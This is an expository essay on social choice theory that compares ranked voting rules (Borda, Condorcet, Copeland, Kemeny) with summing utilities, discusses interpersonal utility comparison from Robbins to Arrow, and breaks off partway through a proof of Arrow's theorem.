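# Combining Stakeholders' Rankings of Actions by Voting, Without Comparing How Strongly People Care

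## Rankings, utilities and the problem of comparing people

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Voting is its oldest subject. In the late eighteenth century, the French scholars Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet disagreed about how to count ranked ballots, and researchers still disagree in much the same way. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow reframed the problem in terms of axioms and proofs. Computer scientists have since applied the same rules to decisions made by machines and to training language models on many people's preferences.

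In a vote on rankings, each person puts the options in order, and a fixed procedure turns the orders into a result. Nobody has to state how much they care or work out whether one person's disappointment would outweigh another's relief. Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether this is a strength or a weakness of the method.

### The setting

A stakeholder is a person or group whose view counts in the decision, and an action is one of the options, with finitely many of each. Writers on elections prefer "voter" and "candidate", and economists often write "alternative" for an action. Each stakeholder has a ranking of the actions from best to worst, here without ties. A profile is the full list of rankings, one for each stakeholder. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that takes a profile and returns a winning action, a collective ranking of all the actions, or a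 lottery over the actions.

Suppose that eleven stakeholders must settle on one of three actions, A, B and C, and that their profile looks like this:

| Stakeholders | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

It isn't obvious which action should win. Five stakeholders rank A first, more than for any other action, but a majority would take six. Four of the others rank A last.

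*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) illustrates voting rules with the Eurovision song contest. Each country ranks the songs and gives 12 points to its top song, 10 to the next, and 8 down to 1 to the eight after that. The totals give the European ranking. The definition of a voting rule is broad enough to include bad ones, such as "Do whatever stakeholder number seven wants." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats a rule as a table that matches every possible profile with a result. Three actions allow six rankings, so for eleven stakeholders the table needs 6 to the power 11 entries, about 363 million. Nobody can choose between rules by reading tables that long, so theorists compare the rules' general properties.

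### What a ranking leaves out

Osborne and Rubinstein point out that rankings alone cannot show that a person prefers a to b more than she prefers c to d, or that one person prefers a to b more than somebody else prefers b to a. Among the eleven stakeholders, the five who rank A over B over C may think B almost as good as A, or barely better than C. The profile also doesn't show whether one of those five would lose more by getting C than one of the four would lose by getting A.

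Utilities are the usual way to add information to a ranking about how strongly a person prefers one action to another. A utility is a number assigned to an action, with higher numbers for actions the person likes better. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and 3, 2, 1 is equivalent to 100, 2, 1. If the sizes of the gaps also carry information, on that person's own scale, the utility is cardinal.

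The standard way to measure the gaps between a person's ranked actions uses gambles and goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. For one of the five, we set the utility of her best action, A, to 1 and that of her worst, C, to 0. We then offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Her utility for B is the value of p at which she doesn't mind which she gets. If it is 0.8, B is a good second best for her. Another of the five might have a utility of 0.1 for B and still rank the three actions exactly as she does.

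The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends was only a convenience. If we multiply all her numbers by 50 and add 10, C, B and A stand at 10, 50 and 60. The lottery that gives A with probability 0.8 now has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, which is again the number for B. In general, if v is the old scale and w = αv + β is the new one, with α positive, then every lottery's expected value changes from E to αE + β, because the probabilities add up to 1. The lotteries therefore stay in the same order. Denti's (2015) lecture notes, *Expected Utility*, give a short proof of the converse, that two scales describe the same preferences over lotteries only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Squaring the original numbers keeps A, B and C in the same order (1, 0.64, 0) but changes the preferences, since the lottery that gives A with probability 0.8 is still worth 0.8 and would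 now beat B instead of equalling it.

Rescaling doesn't change the ratios of gaps. On either scale, the gap between C and B is four times the gap between B and A, so "B is much closer to A than to C" describes something real about this stakeholder's preferences. But a gap of 40 between B and C has no meaning by itself, just as a difference of 40 degrees has none until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

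The method assumes that people treat gambles consistently, and many don't. Osborne and Rubinstein report the answers of 7,932 students to two hypothetical choices. One was between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The other was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The most common combination, chosen by 44% of the students, was the 20% chance of $4,000 and the certain $3,000. On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, choosing the certain $3,000 implies that its utility is above 0.8, but choosing the 20% chance of $4,000 implies that it is below 0.8. About half the students gave answers that a single scale could fit. So even for one person, a cardinal utility is much harder to obtain than a ranking, and the result may depend on which gambles the investigator offers.

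### Two people against one

Suppose everyone does have a reliable cardinal scale. A natural way for a group to decide is then to add up everyone's utilities and choose the action with the largest total. For example, three people are choosing between actions X and Y. Two prefer X by 1 unit each, and the third prefers Y by 3 units.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 |
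| Person 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 |
| Sum with person 3's numbers divided by 3 | 2 | 1 |

Y has the higher total, 3 to 2. Dividing the third person's numbers by 3 leaves her preferences unchanged, but X then has the higher total, 2 to 1. Any divisor above 1.5 has this effect. Shifting her scale doesn't change the winner. If 100 is added to both of her numbers, the totals become 102 and 103, and Y is still one unit ahead. The problem therefore comes only from the size of her unit. None of these changes affects the three rankings or the two-to-one majority for X.

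One reading of the example is that adding the numbers was never justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition under which each person's scale can be stretched and shifted separately without losing information. Under that condition, the third person's original numbers and her divided ones describe the same situation, so if a procedure picks Y from one set and X from the other, the difference comes only from the notation. It is like calling one plank longer than another because its number is bigger, when one carpenter measured in centimetres and the other in inches. Lionel Robbins in 1932 and Arrow in 1951 based the case for using rankings alone on doubts like these.

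The example is slightly worse for the sum than it looks, because the gamble method could not have produced the 3. With only two actions, the method gives everyone a 1 for the action they prefer and a 0 for the other. The 3 must have come from somewhere else, such as a comparison with some further outcome or a judgement that the third person has more at stake.

But people make that kind of judgement all the time, and on the other reading it is the vote that went wrong. The philosopher List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, describes a cook who replaces Marmite pâté with chocolate crêpes on the menu. One guest grew up where nobody eats Marmite and finds it revolting, while a British connoisseur would give it up with only moderate regret. If two such connoisseurs dine with the one revolted guest, their preferences follow the same pattern as the table above,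 with Marmite as X, and Marmite wins a majority vote. If the guest's disgust really is three times as large as a connoisseur's regret, then dividing her numbers by 3 discards a fact about her, and rankings alone don't include that fact.

The philosopher Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that comparing how strongly different people care is legitimate when judging how well a vote turned out. The game theorist Shapley (1967) held in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that such comparisons are unavoidable in bargaining, where the parties have to decide "how badly they want it" as well as what they want.

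The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but they differ on whether any fact makes the 3 right or wrong, and whether anyone could discover it. List takes a middle position. He grants that several incompatible ways of assigning utilities to people will fit all the evidence of how they behave, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He compares the problem to translation. Rival ways of translating a language can fit everything its speakers do, yet people still translate by relying on settled conventions. For utility, the convention might be to assume that some observable sign goes with the same amount of utility in everyone.

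This seems a fair description of what the cook does, but it is a less reassuring basis for a contested decision, because somebody has to choose the sign. If a different measure put the guest's disgust at 1.4 times a connoisseur's regret, instead of 3 times, the cook would put the Marmite back in.

### Gaps, comparisons and equal weight

People discussing the three-person example often confuse three things: knowing the gaps on one person's scale, comparing those gaps between people, and giving people equal weight. Each is possible without the others.

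The gamble method measures the gaps between actions for one person at a time. An investigator could use it on all eleven stakeholders and learn how close each one's middle action is to their best and worst, but she would still have eleven separate scales and no way to convert between them. To add the scales up, she would need what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interpersonal unit comparability, which means that anyone who multiplies one person's numbers by some factor must multiply everyone's by the same factor, though each person's scale may have its own zero. People can also be compared without cardinal scales. "She would be worse off under X than he would be under Y" compares levels of well-being, and it can be true even if nobody knows how large any of the gaps are.

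Equal weight is a different sort of requirement, because it constrains the rule and makes no claim about anyone's feelings. Theorists call it anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two stakeholders swap rankings. The table of eleven stakeholders relies on this by giving only the number of stakeholders with each ranking, which is all that an anonymous rule can use. This reduces the 363 million profiles to 4,368 possible sets of counts.

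Majority voting is anonymous, and so is the sum of utilities in the corresponding sense, because it stays the same if people swap their numbers. The third person decided the result under the sum because of the size of her gap, and anyone else with the same gap would have decided it too. Defenders of either method can therefore truthfully say that they treat people equally, since voting gives every person the same weight while the sum does this for every unit of gain.

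If the third person has three votes, Y wins by 3 to 2, the same figures as in the original sum, but the rule is no longer anonymous. Her extra votes may also have nothing to do with how much she cares. For example, she might own three shares in the company where the others own one each.

Relative utilitarianism does not fit neatly into these distinctions. It rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst action to 1 for their best, then adds them. In the three-person example, this amounts to dividing the third person's numbers by 3, so X wins. Baccelli (2022) notes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that the procedure needs no common unit, since it gives the same answer however anyone stretches or shifts their own scale. One can adopt it as a convention of fairness that gives each person the same range, without believing that everyone's best and worst actions are equally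 far apart in well-being. That belief is open to an objection raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it may be unfair to treat a modest eater, content with cheap food, as exactly as well off as someone whom only caviar will satisfy.

Most social choice theorists now hold that a group can decide without comparing people's welfare, and relative utilitarianism is one of the standard examples. Baccelli argues that relative utilitarianism does compare welfare, because it compares how far up each person's range an action lies. He says rules that use only rankings also compare people, though in something other than welfare. Borda's rule gives an action one point for every action that a stakeholder ranks below it, so it treats a step down one person's list as equal to a step down anyone else's. This compares positions on lists, which Baccelli distinguishes from comparing welfare.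 An action gets no extra points if one of those steps would be a disaster for a stakeholder.

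## 1770 to 1785: Borda's points and Condorcet's majorities

Borda designed his points to replace plurality, the ordinary method of his day, in which each elector names one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. In the eleven-stakeholder profile, five people rank A over B over C, four rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Plurality picks A, with five first places to B's four and C's two.

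Borda said he had presented his ideas to the French Academy of Sciences in June 1770, but they didn't appear in print until 1784. Condorcet's long essay on probability and majority decisions came out in 1785. Both men had medieval forerunners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ramon Llull with pairwise majority voting and Nicolas Cusanus with a variant of Borda's points.

### The trouble with first places

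The main example that Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, uses against plurality has 21 electors:

| Electors | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A has the most first places, with 8 to B's 7 and C's 6. Yet 13 of the 21 electors put A last, and either B or C would beat A by 13 to 8 in a two-candidate election. B and C lose because they split the votes of those 13. Borda compared them to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

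He blamed the ballot, because an elector who writes down only B's name gives no information about whether she puts C second or last. Condorcet made the same complaint with an example of 60 voters, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection* (2020). A has 23 first places, B has 19 and C has 18, but C would beat A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19. Both men wanted electors to hand in full rankings. They disagreed about how to count the rankings, although both of their methods elect C in these two examples.

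### Points for places

The Borda count gives an action one point for every action that a stakeholder ranks below it, then adds up the points from all stakeholders. With three actions, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. In Borda's example, C gets 26 points, B 21 and A 16, which is the reverse of their order by number of first places.

Borda showed that the same totals come from two-way votes. A stakeholder who ranks an action above two others would vote for it in two contests, so an action's points equal the votes it would collect in all its contests together. For the eleven stakeholders, the votes are as follows:

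| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| C | 6 | 2 | – | 8 |

B wins by a single point, because all five of A's supporters put it second.

Borda gives a two-part defence of making second place worth exactly half as much as first. If an elector ranks A over B over C, her estimate of B's merit could lie anywhere between her estimates of A's and C's, and we have no reason to put it nearer to one than to the other. And since the electors are equals, he says, a given place must be worth the same on everyone's list.

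The first part is an argument from ignorance, and a decent one for three actions. If a person's utilities for the three are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution, the middle one will on average lie halfway between the others. The argument works less well for longer lists. With four draws from a bell curve, the average gaps are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73 standard deviations, so a step in the middle of the list should count for slightly less than a step at either end. The second part seems weaker, because giving people equal weight doesn't require giving their steps equal size.

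For the eleven stakeholders, the winner depends on this assumption. If a first place is worth 1, a last place 0 and a second place s, then A gets 5 + 2s and B gets 4 + 5s, so B wins only if s is above one third. Suppose we measured everyone's utilities with gambles, on the same scale from 0 to 1. If all five of A's supporters put B at 0.8, B's total would be 8, and A's could not exceed 7. If they put B at 0.1, B's total would be 4.5, and A's would be at least 5. The rankings are the same in both cases. Borda's rule has no information about how strongly people care, so it uses the number of steps between actions in each ranking instead.

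Borda also worked out how many first places an action needs before plurality and his points are certain to agree. With three actions, the worst case for A is that everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it last, while B is first on all those lists and second on the rest. If there are E electors and y of them rank A first, A has 2y points and B has 2(E − y) + y. A is then ahead only if y is more than two thirds of E. With four actions the threshold is three quarters, and with as many actions as electors it is unanimity, which Borda thought might justify the way "a nation of the North" elected its king. (The Academy's summary of his memoir names the nation as Poland.)

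He meant this calculation as a test of how far to trust plurality, but one can also use it to criticize his own rule. If 60 people out of 100 rank A over B over C and the other 40 rank B over C over A, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins even though a majority ranks A first. This result may appeal to someone who wants a compromise, because nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last, but it will not appeal to someone who thinks a majority should get its way.

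### Majorities that go round in a circle

Condorcet knew Borda's proposal well because, as Barnett notes, he had arranged for its publication. In his essay he attributes it to "a celebrated Geometer" without naming Borda. Condorcet proposed using the rankings to hold a majority vote on each pair of actions, and choosing the action that beats every other, if there is one. This action is now called the Condorcet winner, and the size of its majorities does not matter.

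The eleven-stakeholder profile has no Condorcet winner. A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. Whichever action the group settles on, a majority would prefer another. This is a majority cycle, and it occurs even though each stakeholder's ranking is consistent.

The cycle arises because the three majorities consist of different people. The seven who prefer A to B are the group of five and the pair. The nine who prefer B to C are the group of five and the group of four. Anyone in both majorities must also prefer A to C, but only the group of five is in both, and five is not a majority of eleven. The other six prefer C to A. So even when each person's ranking is consistent, there can be majorities for A over B and for B over C without a majority for A over C.

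A stakeholder with a consistent ranking can belong to at most two of the three majorities in a cycle. With eleven stakeholders, the sizes of the three majorities can therefore add up to at most 22, and here 7, 9 and 6 add up to exactly that. So at least one majority in any three-way cycle contains no more than two thirds of the voters. Condorcet seems to have had this threshold in mind when he wrote, in Barnett's translation, that contradictions cannot arise if every proposition needs "a plurality of one third", meaning a lead of one third of the voters.

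Condorcet met the problem in a second example with 60 voters, of whom 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A. He kept majority voting, but took such a result as a sign that the voters were uncertain and asked which of the three majorities was least likely to be right.

### Peter, Paul and Jack

Condorcet bases his case against Borda on an election with 81 voters, which *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) reproduces. The candidates are Peter, Paul and Jack, called A, B and C here.

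| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins on points, with 109 to A's 101 and C's 33. B has 39 first places and 31 second places, A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and each has 11 last places. B therefore scores more than A under any point values that make a first place worth more than a second.

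B's lead comes from the ballots that rank C between A and B. Ten people rank B first, C second and A last, so each gives B a lead of two points over A instead of one. Only one person ranks the three in the reverse order. B therefore gains a net nine extra points, which cancel A's majority of one and leave B eight ahead. If a gap of two steps is a sign of a stronger preference, there is a case for giving those ten ballots the extra weight. Condorcet objected that the points mix up votes comparing A with B and votes comparing either of them with C, and that a method relying on such "irrelevant factors" was bound to lead to error.

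An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* makes his objection harder to dismiss. There are 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 11 to 10, but B wins on points, with 44 to C's 38. All 21 voters prefer B to D. Yet if D withdraws and everyone keeps the other three in the same order, C wins on points, by 24 to 23. The seven people in the third row had put B two steps above C only because D was between them. Their feelings about B and C have presumably not changed, so the number of steps was a poor measure of those feelings. Scoring by steps also gives people a reason to put forward extra candidates, or to rank a rival lower than they honestly would.

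Borda's defenders have a good reply, based on the same 81 voters. Those voters include a group of 33, with ten people for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and one for each of ACB, CBA and BAC. In this group, every candidate is in each position 11 times, and the three majorities form a symmetrical cycle of 21 to 12. A rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must declare a tie. Of the other 48 people, 20 rank A over B over C and 28 rank B over A over C, so B is the obvious winner. Condorcet's method therefore picks B for the 48 and no winner for the 33, but picks A when all 81 vote together.

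This breaks a condition that theorists call reinforcement: if two separate groups would both accept an action, the combined group should choose from the actions that both accept. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, list a theorem by Young that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition and three others: it treats the actions alike, declares all the actions tied when every pairwise vote is tied, and follows the ranking of a lone voter.

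Supporters of A can answer that the 33 people are tied only as long as C is a serious contender. Between A and B, 21 of the 33 prefer A, so setting them aside discards A's lead. Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who favour electing the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who favour the Borda winner.

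The weight we should give the objection about D probably depends on where the list of actions comes from. If the list is fixed and covers the possibilities fairly evenly, the number of actions someone ranks between B and A may well be some evidence of how far apart they are for her. That number is much weaker evidence if anyone can add to the list.

### Two ways to finish Condorcet's method

Condorcet's method needs an extra rule for cases in which no action beats all the others. The simplest is Copeland's rule, which the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. It gives an action one point for each majority contest it wins and half a point for each tie. Osborne and Rubinstein describe this rule as pairwise contests. A Condorcet winner always comes first. In the eleven-stakeholder profile, each action wins one contest and loses one, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. With three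 actions and no tied contests, either there is a Condorcet winner or each action has one win, so the rule can separate the actions in a cycle only when there are at least four actions.

Copeland's rule ignores the sizes of the majorities, which are quite unequal here. B beats C by 9 to 2, but C beats A by only 6 to 5. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that uses these sizes. Each stakeholder's ranking of the three actions contains three pairwise judgements, so the eleven rankings contain 33. Kemeny's rule picks the collective ranking that agrees with the most of these judgements. The ranking A over B over C agrees with 21 of them, because seven stakeholders rank A over B, nine rank B over C, and five rank A over C.

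| Collective ranking | Agreements out of 33 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 21 |
| B, C, A | 19 |
| B, A, C | 18 |
| C, A, B | 15 |
| A, C, B | 14 |
| C, B, A | 12 |

So Kemeny's rule puts A first, while Borda's puts B first. Kemeny's rule overrules only one majority, the six voters who prefer C to A. In a three-way cycle, it always drops the narrowest majority and keeps the other two. In Condorcet's cycle with 60 voters, the narrowest majority is the 33 to 27 for A over B, so the resulting ranking is B, C, A.

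Comparing every possible ranking becomes impractical as the list grows, since ten actions have 3,628,800 rankings. Faster methods exist, but *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. Other rules settle a cycle by chance, and maximal lotteries are the best-known example.

Condorcet may have had Kemeny's rule in mind 170 years earlier. In his preface, he says to take the majorities in order of size, starting with the largest, and to stop as soon as they produce a result. With the eleven stakeholders, we would accept B over C and then A over B, which gives the ranking A, B, C before we reach C over A. His instructions for more than three candidates are unclear, and the historian of mathematics Isaac Todhunter complained of their "obscurity and self-contradiction". Young (1988),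 in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, argues that they were based on a correct statistical rule for finding the most likely ranking, which is the same as Kemeny's rule. This reading is convincing for three candidates, but for more it is a reconstruction, and Young himself writes in the later paper that Condorcet "seems to have become confused" and did not get the right answer.

The statistics depend on Condorcet's assumption that one ranking is objectively correct and that voters are trying to find it. He also assumed that when comparing any two actions, each voter picks the better one with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. Young gives the example of 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as if it is wrong. For the eleven stakeholders, if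 A, B, C is the correct ranking, then 21 of their judgements were right and 12 were wrong, which has a probability proportional to p²¹(1 − p)¹². The votes are more probable under a ranking that agrees with more of the judgements, so Kemeny's ranking, which agrees with the most, is the most likely one.

The action at the top of the most likely ranking isn't necessarily the one most likely to be best. Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best action, and this can happen with the eleven stakeholders. The chance that B is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put B first, which have 19 and 18 agreements. The two that put A first have 21 and 14. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and p is 0.6, the chance of being best is 55% for A and 39% for B. If p is only 0.52, B is slightly ahead, at 38% to 36%. Condorcet's assumptions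 therefore support Borda's winner, B, in this example when voters are little better than chance (p below about 0.54), and Kemeny's winner, A, when they are more reliable.

All of this applies to a jury, or to a board whose members agree on the goal and differ about the means, but not to stakeholders who rank the actions differently because they want different things. In that case there is no probability p of their being right. Kemeny's rule can still be defended as a compromise because it overrules as few pairwise judgements as possible, 12 out of 33 in this case. But it counts all 12 equally, whether the person overruled would barely notice or would lose a great deal.

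## 1932 to 1951: The case for rankings alone, and Arrow's theorem

British economists of the early twentieth century would have weighed those losses instead of counting them. In the utilitarian tradition, a policy is good if it adds more to people's total satisfaction than it takes away. Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) made welfare economics a separate field, thought of a community's economic welfare in this way. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, quotes him defining it as the balance of the satisfactions people get from using the national income over the dissatisfactions of producing it.

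Satisfaction in this sense is a feeling, which is different from wanting something. Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), noted that people sometimes want things that then disappoint them, so the strength of a desire is an unreliable guide to the satisfaction that follows. The gamble method measures how much people want each action, so even if it worked perfectly, it would not measure the satisfaction that Pigou wanted to add up.

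### Whose satisfaction is greater?

The best-known use of such sums was an argument for moving income from the rich to the poor. The more pounds a person has, the less they value another one. A rich person therefore values their last pound less than a poor person values theirs, so moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one raises total satisfaction, provided production doesn't suffer. Robbins (1932) wrote in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that most English economists took this as an axiom, but he thought it had no scientific basis.

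He objected to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. When someone buys a loaf for sixpence, her choice shows that she prefers the loaf to anything else she could have had for the money. It doesn't show whether she gains more from the exchange than the baker does, and the theory of prices doesn't require that comparison.

Robbins argued that if we disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another, we can ask him, or offer him both and watch which he chooses. He thought neither method could show whether the man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Testing their blood, he wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction." Each man may claim to get more, but neither can look into the other's mind to compare.

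Robbins granted that people compare one another's satisfaction every day, but said that these comparisons rely on conventions, which differ between times and places. A visitor from a caste society might insist that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower one. We could call this hateful, but no observation would prove him wrong. Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and believed that societies built on any other assumption were unstable. He objected only to presenting the assumption as a scientific finding.

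Robbins saw another gap in the argument for redistribution. Even if somebody showed that a policy raised total satisfaction, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to adopt it. Scarantino points out that Robbins treated comparing people's satisfactions and saying which ends are desirable as two separate kinds of unscientific valuation.

Later writers have often attributed to Robbins a stronger view than he held. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment from 1938, he called the practical implications of his differences with a critic "very slender". Mises Wire, the blog of an institute that promotes the Austrian school of economics, says the school holds that welfare economics must ban comparisons of utility between people, but acknowledges that Robbins did not dismiss them as meaningless.

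The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's 1951 statement that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Robbins thought that nobody could test the claim made by the visitor from the caste society, but on Arrow's view the visitor makes no meaningful claim. Nor does anyone who says that the guest's disgust at Marmite was three times a connoisseur's regret.

Robbins's point about evidence is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't by itself justify voting. Giving every stakeholder's ranking the same weight is also a value judgement that no observation supports, so by his standards voting is no more scientific than adding up utilities. Voting does require fewer assumptions, because it depends on a view about how to treat people but not on any claim about how strongly each of them feels.

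Reviewers in the 1930s were mostly hostile to the *Essay*, according to Scarantino, yet by 1939 economists were trying to give advice without comparing people. Nicholas Kaldor, one of Robbins's former students, proposed preferring one state of the economy to another if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never paid. Tibor Scitovsky found that this test can favour X over Y and also Y over X, as Arrow reports in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow thought that approving only changes that harm nobody was too weak a rule to guide policy. Abolishing a tax on one good might allow a redistribution that makes everyone better off, but there are usually many such redistributions, and someone still has to choose among them.

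### What rankings offer

People who favour ranked ballots usually give several reasons for them, and only some of these can be proved.

A rule that uses only rankings needs no common unit, because rankings contain no units. Its result also stays the same if anyone's utilities are stretched, shifted or changed in any other way that keeps them in order, such as squaring 1, 0.8 and 0. A harsh judge who never gives more than 6 out of 10 has as much influence as a generous one who never gives less than 7.

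The converse is also true. If two lists of numbers put the actions in the same order, some increasing rescaling turns one list into the other. A rule that is unaffected by every such rescaling must therefore give the same result whenever the rankings are the same, so it is a rule on rankings, whatever its form. Such a rule can't use any information about strength beyond what the order itself suggests. A rule can use more of that information if it only has to be unaffected by some rescalings. Relative utilitarianism, for example, is unaffected by stretching or shifting the numbers, but squaring them can change its result.

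Ranked ballots also prevent anyone from gaining influence by reporting larger numbers. Under a plain sum of reported utilities, a stakeholder who multiplies her numbers by a thousand will probably decide the outcome. Under the Borda count with three actions, one ballot can give A a lead of at most two points over B. But this protection comes from capping each ballot's effect, and a ballot that asks for marks between 0 and 10 has a cap too. A stakeholder may still gain on a ranked ballot by reporting a false order.

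No theorem can settle whether people find rankings easier to give. Rankings are plausibly easier than answers about gambles, given how many of Osborne and Rubinstein's students answered inconsistently. It is less obvious that they are easier than marks out of ten, because ranking ten actions means settling the order of 45 pairs, while marking them takes ten numbers.

Some people may not have a ranking to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) mentions experiments in which people chose between options two at a time, and their choices often formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The mathematician Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that a person may prefer whichever option is better on more criteria. Someone comparing three flats by rent, size and location could then have cyclic preferences, with each flat beating the next on two of the three criteria.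 If a form requires her to rank the flats, she will produce an order, but part of it will result from that requirement rather than from her preferences.

The claim that rankings are easier to check comes closest to Robbins's argument. His test of asking people what they prefer and watching what they choose works well for loaves of bread, but less well for collective decisions. No stakeholder chooses alone where the town builds its hospital, so there is little behaviour to compare with her ballot. How much easier rankings are to check than marks or utilities is again an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of decision.

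### Arrow's conditions

Arrow started with conditions that a rule ought to meet and asked which rules meet them, whereas Borda and Condorcet had each started with a rule and looked for its merits. He wanted a full collective ranking, not just a winner. His example was a community choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The community expects to face this choice repeatedly, sometimes with some of the options unavailable. If it has a ranking, it can always take the highest available option, which it can't always do if it has a majority cycle.

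In the form that is now standard, the theorem concerns a finite number of stakeholders, at least two, and at least three actions. It has five conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- The result is always a complete and transitive collective ranking. Any two actions are in order or tied, and if X is at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
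- If every stakeholder ranks X over Y, so does the collective ranking. This is unanimity.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each stakeholder orders X and Y. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning no single stakeholder whose preference for any X over any Y always becomes the collective one, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five.

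Majority voting meets every condition when there are only two actions, and the difficulty begins when there are three. May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two actions that handles every profile, treats the voters alike, treats the actions alike, and lets any voter who switches sides break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as one of the formal arguments for majority rule.

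Arrow required a rule to work only for profiles that could occur. If we know that people care only about their own share, for instance, we can ignore rankings in which someone prefers less for herself. But he showed that this kind of knowledge helps very little. Suppose two people share ten units each of two goods, and the three actions give the first person 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3 units, with the rest going to the second. Switching from one action to another always gives each person more of one good and less of the other, so even a selfish person might rank the three actions in any order.

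His 1950 paper derived unanimity from two other conditions: that an action never falls in the collective ranking because people come to like it better, and that no collective preference is fixed in advance.

### The proof

One way to prove the theorem is to show that any group that can impose its wishes can be narrowed down to a single person who can do the same. A group is decisive if, for every pair of actions X and Y, the collective ranking puts X over Y whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else wants. Unanimity makes the group of all stakeholders decisive.

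The proof first shows that a group which wins once against everyone else's opposition is decisive. Suppose a rule puts A over B when all the members of a group rank A over B and all other stakeholders rank B over A. Take any third action C and consider this profile:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of the group | A, B, C |
| Everyone else | B first, with A and C below it in either order |

The collective ranking puts A over B by supposition and B over C by unanimity, so by transitivity it puts A over C. But we left open how people outside the group order A and C. By independence, the collective order of A and C depends only on how people order those two. The collective ranking therefore puts A over C in every profile where all the group's members do.

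Now let the members rank C over A over B, and let everyone else put A last, with B and C in either order. The collective ranking puts C over A by unanimity and A over B by supposition, so it puts C over B. The outsiders' order of B and C again made no difference, so the group gets C over B whenever its members all rank C over B.

Because the group wins on "A over B", it also wins on "A over C" and "C over B". The same two arguments, applied to these new pairs, show that it wins on the rest. From "A over C" we get "B over C", as well as "A over B" against any pattern of opposition. From "C over B" we get "C over A", and from "B over C" we get "B over A". If there are more than three actions, we add the others one at a time in the same way.

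It remains to show that a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. The profile of eleven stakeholders is exactly what we need. Suppose that the five and the four together are decisive:

| Stakeholders | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five | A | B | C |
| The four | B | C | A |
| The two outside the group | C | A | B |

All nine members rank B over C, so the collective ranking does too. Now look at where it puts A and C.

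If it puts A over C, the five have won against everyone else, because the four and the two all rank C over A. One such win is enough to make the five decisive by themselves.

If it doesn't put A over C, then C is at least level with A. B is above C, so B is above A. Only the four rank B over A, so they have won against everyone else and are decisive by themselves.

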